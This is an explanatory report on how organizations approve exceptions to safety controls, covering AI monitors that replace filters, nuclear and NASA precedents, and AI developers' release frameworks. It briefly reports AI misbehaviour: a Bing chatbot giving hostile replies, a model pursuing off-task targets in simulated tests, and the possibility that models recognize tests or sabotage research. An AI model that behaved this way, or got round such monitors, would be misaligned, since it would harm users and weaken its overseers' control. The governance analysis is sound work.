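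Harmful requests are so rare that a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one, too few to measure the rate. The insurer can instead run the monitor alongside the filter before switching anything off. Reviewers would read the roughly 3,095 requests that the filter blocks in a month, pick out the 95 harmful ones, and count how many of them the monitor also flags. This count would leave out the five harmful requests that got past the filter, so testers should write additional harmful requests in disguised wording.

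Small tests give imprecise estimates of how many harmful requests a monitor stops. If the monitor stops 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Between 19 and 64 of the insurer's 100 harmful requests could then pass, or roughly four to thirteen times the baseline. If the monitor stops 60 of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. An approver who cannot wait for a larger test should assume that the monitor's true rate is at the low end of the interval.

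The number of harmful requests can also rise, because people who discover that the filter is off may tell others. If 300 harmful requests arrive instead of 100, a monitor that still stops 60% of them lets 120 through instead of 40.

Narrowing the exception can help more than improving the monitor. Suppose the insurer switches off the filter only for customers with a serious injury claim, who send 10 of the 100 harmful requests. On average, the filter lets through 4.5 of the other 90, and the monitor lets through 4 of the 10. The total is 8.5, or 1.7 times the baseline. If the filter were off for everyone, the monitor would have to stop 91.5% of harmful requests to achieve the same total.

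### How to test a compensating control

The PCI Security Standards Council provides a worksheet for compensating controls, which substitute for controls its rules require. A company states the objective of the original control, the risk of not having it, how the substitute addresses both, and how the company tested the substitute and will maintain it. A control that the rules already require for the same item does not count. For example, a company that sends passwords without encryption cannot use its password complexity rules as a substitute, because anyone who intercepts a complex password can still read it. A control that the rules require only for another area may count.

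The insurer therefore could not claim credit for logging requests if its AI standard already requires logs for the assistant. In *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, the PCI Security Standards Council also says that an assessor who helped design a control cannot assess it. An engineer who built a monitor, for example, will naturally test it on the attacks it was built to catch. The Council adds that a control's documentation should make sense without unwritten background knowledge.

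A control also has to act before the harm. The insurer's monitor holds a suspicious answer until somebody has checked it. If it only flagged answers for review the next morning, all 100 harmful requests would get through, and the monitor would reduce future harm only by identifying accounts to suspend. Next-day review may be enough for a fraud that takes weeks of requests, but it does little about a single dangerous recipe. The request should also specify whether, when nobody is available to check, answers wait, which annoys customers, or go out unchecked.

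Controls should fail independently. Otherwise, two controls listed on a form can provide little more protection than one. If the insurer adds a second monitor that also stops 60% of harmful requests, and the two make unrelated mistakes, only 16 of 100 harmful requests get past both. If they miss the same requests, 40 still pass. Two monitors built on the same language model will probably miss many of the same requests. They may also share a server, so a single outage would disable both.

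Nuclear power provides a physical example. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to electrical cables, which burned for seven hours. The plant had backup safety equipment, but the fire damaged the cables for both the main and backup equipment. Investigators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the two sets of cables were too close together.

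When a control depends on human review, the exception request should name the employees who will do it, because the company may not have enough staff. If the insurer's monitor flags just 0.5% of requests to the AI system, reviewers get about 5,000 a month. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 417 hours, more than two full-time employees' work, to find 60 harmful requests.

The NRC distinguishes between feasible and reliable human actions. If a worker closes a valve in time in one of three attempts, the action is feasible but not necessarily reliable. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. The NRC's criteria include spare time to recover from mistakes, working equipment, training, regular demonstrations, and enough staff without counting the fire brigade. An AI company could likewise make sure its reviewers would not also have to respond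 to a major attack.

Even when a human control is well defined, people may not carry it out. A fire watch is a person who looks for signs of fire while some other protection is out of order. One plant's rules defined a "continuous" fire watch as a patrol that came by at least every 15 minutes, but NRC staff concluded in 1998 that the watcher had to stay in the area at all times. The NRC (2008) announced that a fire protection specialist on the midnight shift at the San Onofre plant in California had falsified records of hourly patrols from April 2001 to December 2006. The agency judged that the missed patrols had low safety significance because other fire defenses were in place, but it was concerned that managers had not supervised the patrols for five years.

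The records at San Onofre looked complete, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. A company can check its reviewers more directly by adding test requests it knows are harmful to the queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

### Temporary fire patrols that lasted for years

After the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC required plants to protect at least one set of shutdown equipment from fire, for instance with fire-resistant barriers. Until it repaired a defective barrier, a plant could use an "interim compensatory measure", usually a fire watch, without first getting the NRC's approval.

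*Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how nuclear plants used temporary measures when fire protections were defective. At one plant, staff had relied on fire watches, in which workers check for fires, for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in fire barriers. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules required prompt correction of defects but set no limit on how long a temporary measure could last. The NRC also had no central database of such measures, so it could not easily tell how common the practice was. GAO found extended use at more than one plant, but it visited only 10 of the country's 65 nuclear sites and warned that they did not represent the rest.

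GAO recommended that the NRC set a time limit and deadlines for the repairs, but the NRC declined. According to GAO, the NRC acknowledged that long-term use of the measures was "less than ideal" but saw no safety concern, because plants had several layers of protection and inspectors periodically checked a sample of the measures. The NRC did build a central database of fire protection exemptions.

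The NRC and an industry research group later began counting measures that had been in place for more than 18 months. The number of plant areas relying on these measures rose in the second half of 2011, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). NRC officials believed plants were using them while working on a separate electrical problem, but had not confirmed this with an analysis.

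The NRC had a reasonable case. According to agency officials and industry representatives, no fire since 1975 had threatened a US reactor's ability to shut down safely. But serious fires are rare, so a plant can go decades without finding out whether its patrols are good enough. A plant with a working patrol also has less reason to pay for the repair, and the same is probably true of an AI team whose monitor seems to work. The repair plan therefore belongs in the original request, before the substitute makes the repair seem less urgent.

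AI teams have one advantage over the plants because they can test a monitor with thousands of simulated attacks, while a plant cannot set fire to its cables to test a patrol. But attackers adapt to a monitor in a way that a fire does not adapt to a patrol's schedule.

### When the worst outcome is too rare to count

The insurer could estimate its risk because it had 100 harmful requests a month to count. One objection is that there is no such count for the outcomes people fear most from AI, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic. Any probability on the form for these outcomes would be a guess, and multiplying it by other numbers would only make it look more precise. The insurer's count also treats all harmful requests as equal, although one could do more harm than the other 99 combined.

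Nuclear engineers have faced a similar problem in estimating fire risk. Experts told GAO that there had been too few fires at nuclear plants to provide much real-world data. Some plant operators and experts later argued that the lack of data made the NRC's guidance too cautious and could misdirect spending, though GAO reported that the NRC and others disagreed. Missing data can make a risk estimate too high or too low.

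One reply is to use bounds instead of estimates. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The insurer handles 12 million requests a year, so after a year without a catastrophe it can conclude that the rate is below about one in four million requests. That still allows an average of three catastrophes a year. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence about disasters that would be unacceptable even once a century.

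Limits on the possible damage are more useful. If the assistant's payment tool can pay out at most $500 a day, a thief who takes control of the assistant can steal no more than that each day through the tool, however often the monitor fails. Approvers can also ask whether they would still accept the exception if the monitor stopped nothing. For the insurer, this means deciding as if all 100 harmful requests would get through.

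Scenario analysis doesn't require estimating probabilities. The NRC's traditional approach, as GAO describes it, sets out specific accidents that a reactor's design must prevent or withstand. An AI team could similarly assume that a thief has one approved account and work out, step by step, what the thief could get from the model and what would stop the attack. This method covers only scenarios that somebody thinks of and adds to the list. Industry tests in 2001 showed that a fire at a nuclear plant could cause several electrical malfunctions at once or in quick succession, but in 2008 GAO found that plants still typically planned for them one at a time.

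Organizations can prohibit a use outright when no risk estimate would be good enough. Anthropic bans extortion at every tier of its security program, and OpenAI blocks help with biological weapons even for approved researchers, so neither company has to estimate the risk of these uses for each applicant. But a fixed rule can also block harmless cases. At one nuclear plant, two safety systems were 17½ feet apart instead of the required 20. GAO reported that getting an exemption took eight months, even though NRC officials called the safety issue possibly minor or nonexistent.

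The NRC calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that it considers risk analysis alongside other information. According to GAO, it does not endorse a "risk-based" approach to fire protection, in which decisions would rest on the numbers alone. It makes sense to treat AI exceptions the same way. People can use the insurer's arithmetic to show that a narrow exception is safer than a broad one, but not that a catastrophe is unlikely enough to accept. A request that could contribute to a catastrophe therefore needs a hard limit on the damage or a refusal.

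## Who signs, and how independent the signer should be

Someone has to be able to refuse a request, which is hard for a person who benefits from approving it. The insurer with the public claims assistant could require a signature from the head of the product team, from a security or safety officer, or from both. It could also let a committee decide and allow an executive to overrule the committee.

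Outsiders bear most of the harm under every design, so the designs differ in how they divide the gain and the blame within the company.

| Design | Who gains from approval | Who inside the company bears the harm | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner signs | The signer | The signer's unit, in part | The signer only |
| Security or safety officer signs | The product team, not the signer | The signer, mostly through blame | The signer only |
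| Both must sign | One of the two signers | Both | Either one |
| Committee decides, executive can overrule | The executive, and any members from the product side | Everyone a little, and the executive more after overruling | The committee, until the executive overrules it |

An example with invented figures shows the problem with the first design. If each avoided phone call saves $10, switching off the filter is worth $30,000 a month to the product team. Suppose the extra harmful answers cause $50,000 of expected harm a month, but only a tenth of that reaches the team's budget through lawsuits and lost customers. The head of product compares $30,000 with $5,000 and signs, although the exception does more harm than good. A signer who bears a share s of the expected harm H has a reason to approve whenever the benefit exceeds s × H. With a share of one tenth, even a careful and honest signer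 may approve an exception whose expected harm is almost ten times its benefit.

A security officer has the opposite incentive. None of the $30,000 appears in the security budget, but colleagues will blame the officer for an incident. The officer may therefore refuse an exception with an expected harm of only $1,000, and 3,000 customers a month would still have to phone.

Requiring both signatures lets each signer block bad requests the other missed, but it also blocks more good ones. If each signer catches 70% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of bad requests get both signatures, but 19% of good requests fail. The true share of bad requests approved is probably higher than 9%, because the second signer may assume the first has already checked.

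A committee can bring in lawyers and engineers who know things that neither signer does. But if the executive who can overrule the committee also has a launch date to meet, the committee's decision is closer to advice than to a binding decision.

### The authorizing official

The US government uses a version of the first design for its computer systems, but it requires a much more senior signer, called the authorizing official, who accepts a system's risk. NIST's definition of the role covers risk to individuals, other organizations and the nation as well as to the agency, so the official is supposed to count harm to outsiders in full.

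The official bases the decision on a package of documents, which according to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* contains an executive summary, the system's security and privacy plan, the assessment reports, and the plan of action and milestones for fixing known defects. This step is meant to provide accountability. The current federal control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires the official to authorize the system before it starts operating.

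Authorizing officials are not independent of the systems they approve. An older version of the control, in Tenable's *Security Authorization*, describes them as people who oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. It also requires them to be federal employees, so a contractor cannot accept a risk on the government's behalf.

A security officer can demand a repair, but an official with a budget can pay for it, or can shut down the system and take responsibility for the work that stops. That is a good reason to have an authorizing official sign. But that official also needs the system to run. The IRS official who accepted 27 missing or weak controls held this role, so seniority and a formal duty do not guarantee a careful decision.

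If the insurer copied this design, the executive in charge of all claims would sign instead of the head of product. More of the cost of lawsuits would come out of that executive's budget, so the signer's interest would be closer to the company's. Harm that never leads to a lawsuit would still not affect the signer's budget.

### Kansas lets agency heads overrule a refusal

The 2025 policy of Kansas's Information Technology Executive Council allows only the executive branch's chief information security officer, or someone that officer designates, to grant an exception. Up to three people sign the form before the agency sends the request: the owner of the data or system, the agency's chief information officer and the head of the agency. All three work for the agency that wants the exception, so a form with four signatures may have had only one independent check.

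If the security chief refuses, the agency receives a brief explanation. It can still go ahead if it documents that it will assume the risk and its head approves this in writing.

This rule has some merit. An agency head answers for whether people get their benefits or licenses on time, and may know that switching off an old system would hurt more people than a possible break-in. A security chief with an unlimited veto would be making decisions about public services without being responsible for them. Requiring written approval also discourages weak cases, because few managers want their signature beside an expert's refusal if a breach follows.

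The council limits a granted exception to one year and requires a new risk assessment before any extension. It is unclear whether either rule applies when the security chief refuses an exception and the agency assumes the risk anyway. Only the chief can grant an exception, so the agency's decision may not count as one. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the decision must be recorded in the state's central repository of exceptions. If these rules don't apply, the risks the chief refused to approve could have fewer controls than those the chief approved.

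The council defines the risk owner as the person responsible for the business area that the risk affects. If an attacker who breaks into one agency could reach another over a shared network, the head of the first agency has no authority to accept that risk for the second.

An AI company could keep the override and fix these problems by recording every override in the exception register, making it expire sooner than an ordinary exception, and reporting it within days to someone senior to both sides, such as the board of directors. If the risk falls on another division or on a customer, the company could also require that party's consent.

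### The argument for taking waivers away from the program

The investigators of the space shuttle Columbia accident thought that a program with a schedule to meet should not have the power to waive its own technical requirements. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after a piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard the strikes as a maintenance problem.

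According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), program managers have to care about costs and schedules. If they can also waive a requirement, they will weigh safety against a launch date, and the same pressure will affect the advice they get. The investigators therefore wanted an independent technical authority to set the requirements and decide on waivers, with a voice equal to the program manager's.

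NASA already had safety offices, but they depended on the programs they checked. Programs "bought" safety services from the offices at NASA's space centers, so a program's budget affected how much checking it got. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles for the center, the shuttle program and headquarters, so checks that looked separate on the organization chart were done by the same person. The chief ran a prelaunch safety review for headquarters while also advising the shuttle program's manager on safety, and was therefore expected to assess their own work independently.

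The investigators compared NASA with three organizations that had better records. One of them, Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The fleet runs the ships day to day, but within limits that an independent division sets.

The Navy started SUBSAFE, its program to prevent submarines from flooding, two months after losing the USS Thresher in 1963. A SUBSAFE program manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from two other organizations, one that has the final say on technical requirements and one that verifies that submarines comply with them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Navy granted few such waivers, while NASA's requirements were easier to waive.

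The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, checks rockets for the US Air Force. Its staff follow a launch from the design requirements to the countdown and then give the Air Force a letter verifying that the rocket is ready. They face no cost or schedule pressure from the launch. The Air Force's expendable rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector.

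These comparisons are suggestive, but they do not isolate the effect of independent waivers. The investigators looked for what organizations with good records had in common, but not for organizations that had accidents despite having independent signers. Commercial rockets may have failed more often partly because their designs were newer, and Naval Reactors also had intensive training and long-serving leaders. The investigators claimed only that the shuttle program "might" have understood the danger of foam better if it had followed such practices.

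The evidence about NASA itself is stronger, because several reviews had reached the same conclusion. The commission that investigated the Challenger shuttle disaster called for an independent safety office in 1986. GAO reported in 1990 that NASA still did not have an effective one, and another team found in 1999 that the safety organization was not independent enough. NASA had still not given its safety offices central funding when the shuttle Columbia was lost.

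At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are also responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate oversight department. An AI company could do the equivalent by letting the people who designed a monitoring requirement, and who can rerun its tests, decide on exceptions to it, and by giving them a budget that the product team does not control. A compliance officer who can only check that the form is complete would also be independent, but much less useful.

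### What an independent signer may not know

Independent signers can make bad decisions because they know too little about the work. The insurer's product engineers know that the violence filter mostly blocks ordinary claims. A safety officer who sees only a request to switch off the violence filter might refuse it for a bad reason, or approve it because the engineers sound confident.

NASA's safety staff lacked the information they needed to challenge the shuttle program, even though they were not very independent of it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described them as having to choose between approving the program's analyses without scrutiny and trying to win an argument in a meeting against people who nearly always had more information. Moving the safety staff to a separate building with separate funding would not have given them that information.

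The organizations cited as models spent heavily on technical knowledge. Naval Reactors regularly moves key headquarters staff into field positions, and its director serves for at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could test contractors' claims. A small AI company cannot afford that, but it can still give the signer access to the system, a sample of the blocked requests and a few days of an engineer's time.

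Signers can also get too close to the work. The investigators worried that quality inspectors inside NASA's shuttle processing department would become too "familiar" with the program they checked. Rotating signers in from the product team is a reasonable compromise, provided that those who will return to the team do not depend on its manager for their next promotion while they are still signing its exceptions.

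Independent signers can also become a bottleneck. If a safety officer receives 20 requests a week and needs three hours to assess each one, the officer can finish about 13 in a 40-hour week, and the backlog grows by nearly seven a week. After 12 weeks, 80 requests are waiting, and the officer won't get to a new one for about six weeks. The officer will then be under pressure to skim. If business owners could approve the ten smallest requests each week themselves, the officer would need only 30 hours for the other ten and could read them properly.

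This addresses the bottleneck better than dropping independent review altogether. A product manager's knowledge of the system helps most when a mistake would be small and easy to reverse, but an independent signature is most useful when a mistake could irreversibly harm strangers.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models before release. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Accounts differ on whether some people in India were using GPT-4 before the board approved it.

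Microsoft's chatbot tests in India began before GPT-4 existed. Semafor reported in February 2023 that Microsoft said it had started testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Futurism reported that testers were complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's own question forum by late November 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India had received hostile replies from it months before it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. These complaints show that the chatbot was misbehaving in 2022, but not which model it was running on.

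The claim about the safety board became public in June 2024, in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald reprinted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft began the 2022 test without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said the board learned of the test through reports of strange behavior and did nothing to stop a wider release.

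Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record in general terms, but the story includes no response from OpenAI about the test itself.

Microsoft at first denied testing GPT-4 on Bing in India and later confirmed it, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a New Yorker investigation of April 2026. The New Yorker's reporters, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, reported that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's clearance and that OpenAI had advised against the test. So the use of GPT-4 is no longer in dispute, and the claim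 that approval was missing no longer rests only on Kokotajlo's secondhand account.

OpenAI seems to have had little power to stop its partner, Microsoft. The board could formally refuse, but Microsoft could release a model without the board's signature. In June 2023, The Tribune carried a report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against launching a GPT-4 chatbot in Bing too early, and that Microsoft had launched it anyway. Microsoft ran Bing and stood to gain from launching early, while the users in India bore the risk without knowing which model they were talking to.

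A company can close that gap by having its release software block a model from reaching outside users until the board has recorded its approval. In 2002, a space shuttle task force proposed a similar arrangement, in which NASA, its contractor and an independent safety office would each hold one of "three keys" to a launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not consider this a perfect solution, but it agreed that an independent safety function should be able to halt preparations for a flight.

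Even a locked release system fails if an executive can declare that a model does not need review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that chief executive Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. She said this was not true.

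Musk's lawyer contended at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. David Schizer, a governance expert whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a company's board could not accept such a release, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer had not established the facts himself, but his reasoning is sound, because a good outcome does not show that anyone weighed the risk beforehand. The safety board itself should therefore decide, in writing, whether a model needs its review.

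### Matching the signature to the risk

The table below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It lets the people who know the system best approve exceptions with small, reversible risks, and requires a more independent signer as the possible harm to outsiders grows. An organization should assess related exceptions together before choosing a row, because a team could otherwise avoid a more independent signer by splitting one large request into several small ones.

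| Size of risk | Example | Who signs | Who can overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: affects only the team, and the team can reverse it within minutes | Turning off a profanity filter on an internal drafting tool for a week | Business owner, who notifies the safety officer | The business owner's manager |
| Moderate: customers could lose money or privacy, and the company could compensate them | Not storing prompts for one client's project | Business owner and safety officer | A senior executive, in writing, for at most 30 days |
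| Large: outsiders could suffer serious injury or loss | Switching off the violence filter on a public assistant | A senior executive with no launch target for the product, and a safety officer who has rerun the tests | The chief executive only, who must tell the board of directors within a week |
| Catastrophic: many people could die | Removing a block on help with biological weapons | Nobody | Nobody |

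## How AI developers accept risk when they release a model

AI developers' release rules mostly concern the cases in the last row of that table, in which many people could die. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards each one requires.

If a model falls short of a requirement, its developer can hold it back or strengthen the safeguards. The developer can also decide that the existing safeguards are good enough, or rewrite the requirement. In either case, the release goes ahead without anyone recording an exception.

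### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it would create an unprecedented danger. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

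OpenAI staff test each covered model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also report how it could cause harm, what safeguards would prevent that harm, and how much risk would remain. The group can recommend release, further tests or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

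OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently minimize", so no published figure would oblige its leaders to refuse a release. The invented insurer, by contrast, could compare 40 harmful requests with a baseline of 5. OpenAI's leaders can release a model without an exception by concluding that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revised text as a stronger requirement. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also called it better than the old text, but said it generally left out how confident the company had to be in its safeguards.

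### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage, and one concerns AI that dramatically speeds up research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry recommendations on its own.

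Anthropic explains its decisions in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. They must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This is close to a formal risk acceptance, with identifiable signers and written reasons. However, the policy has no rule for what happens if the two signers disagree.

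The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally receive the decision after the two officers make it. The policy gives neither body a specific power to reverse the decision, though a board always has some authority over a chief executive.

The policy also contains something like an exception clause. Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in its latest Risk Report or track noteworthy deviations and report them, generally in a later Risk Report. Staff should make a "strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but this requirement does not cover temporary changes. The policy does not define "temporary" or require an end date. Reports can be six months apart, and each describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so the public might learn of a deviation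 about seven months after it began.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. When a model reaches such a level for misuse, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The company makes the model generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. As at OpenAI, people inside the company make the decision, and the key term, here "adequate", is undefined.

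### Outside reviewers

Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, review parts of its August *Risk Report* (2026). The report's section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, bases its argument on numbered claims, which outsiders can dispute one at a time. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The section also lists reasons the claims could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

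*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a second review, METR also received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

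In that second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reviewer can therefore accept a company's conclusion about risk and still doubt that the company applied its own threshold correctly.

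*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. The day before the filing, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but the difference affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review. Its policy requires one whenever a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it.

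### The first model that OpenAI rated Critical

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold to a model called Astra. Axios first reported the company's concern in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The later dates come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
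|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and promised to revise the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large training run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

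OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed Astra's development but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It could argue that the halt did not yet apply, because it did not rate the model Critical until September 1, and by then it considered the safeguards adequate. On that reading, a company can avoid a full halt by completing its safeguards before it rates a model Critical.

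OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not promise to do so. In August 2026 it was still planning the revision, and on September 28 it reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. OpenAI thus appears to have worked out what a Critical model needed while one was waiting for release. That is a poor time to set a standard, because everyone involved knows which requirements would delay the product.

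OpenAI had evidence for its decision. In one set of tests designed to trick the models, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard or impossible tasks in a simulated environment with tempting targets outside the assignment. Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, although OpenAI designed the tests itself. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5% of prohibited requests, the company also needed filters and monitoring behind the model's own refusals. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

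Safeguards at this level use a lot of computing power and can interrupt work. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Staff are expected to pause the work if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Research teams will therefore have a strong reason to ask for exceptions, and before the first deadline arrives, the company needs to decide who can grant them.

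### When a rival releases a similar model without the safeguard

All three companies have left themselves some room to take fewer precautions if their competitors do. OpenAI may lower a safeguard if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

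The argument for such a clause is that an attacker blocked by one model can use another. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models and four have weak safeguards. The fifth company's strong safeguard then prevents very little harm, but it still blocks honest users and costs money. Relaxing it creates little marginal risk, which is the risk one company adds to what would exist without that company.

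But each of the five companies could truthfully make the same argument about the other four. If an attacker needs only one weak model, each company's marginal risk is close to zero, even though together the companies are responsible for all the harm. The argument also assumes that attackers know which model is weakest and can easily switch to it. Some attackers will give up after one refusal, and the weak rival may fix its model a month later.

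OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival prevents the worst spiral, in which developers repeatedly undercut each other's safeguards. If a rival's safeguards stop 50 of 100 harmful requests and OpenAI's stop 95, OpenAI could drop to 51 but not to 49, provided it also met the condition about overall risk. A third company with the same clause could then cite OpenAI and drop to 52, so the least careful developer would determine how far the others could relax their safeguards. The clause does not require OpenAI to restore the safeguard when the rival improves, so OpenAI could keep the weaker version after the reason for it is gone.

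Under OpenAI's framework, rivals' models can also affect decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The group could give that factor a lot of weight in an ordinary decision, and OpenAI would not have to make the public announcement that formally lowering a requirement involves.

Developers have an interest in arguing that a model's marginal risk is low because rivals' models already pose similar risks. Anthropic guards against this by requiring independent approval. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, which must compare Anthropic with its competitors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' models pose similar risks.

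Anthropic also made two commitments that could delay a model. If it is about to develop a model that crosses its research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors developing such models have strong safety measures, it will match those measures or delay. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. Neither commitment binds it in a close race where some competitors are careful and others are not, though it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

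Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Its reason was much the same as the others gave, that one company's precautions protect society only if its competitors take them too.

Rules that bound every developer equally would make it harder for one to justify a missing safeguard by pointing out that a rival lacks it too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit the speed of AI progress.

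### Changing the rule instead of granting an exception

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the group of thieves that its ASL-3 Security Standard must protect against. The standard is a set of measures against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

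Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The biological and chemical danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a widely shared trick for defeating the filters was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. For AI research, the danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

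Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected at the time that a company should not lower a requirement at the last minute to meet it. Anthropic's reasons may be correct, but they would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no product depended on them. Anthropic could instead have made an exception, releasing the model without protection against these insiders until a fixed date, with a named risk owner and a plan for closing the gap. Changing the footnote required no such plan, and the change applies to every later model under the same standard.

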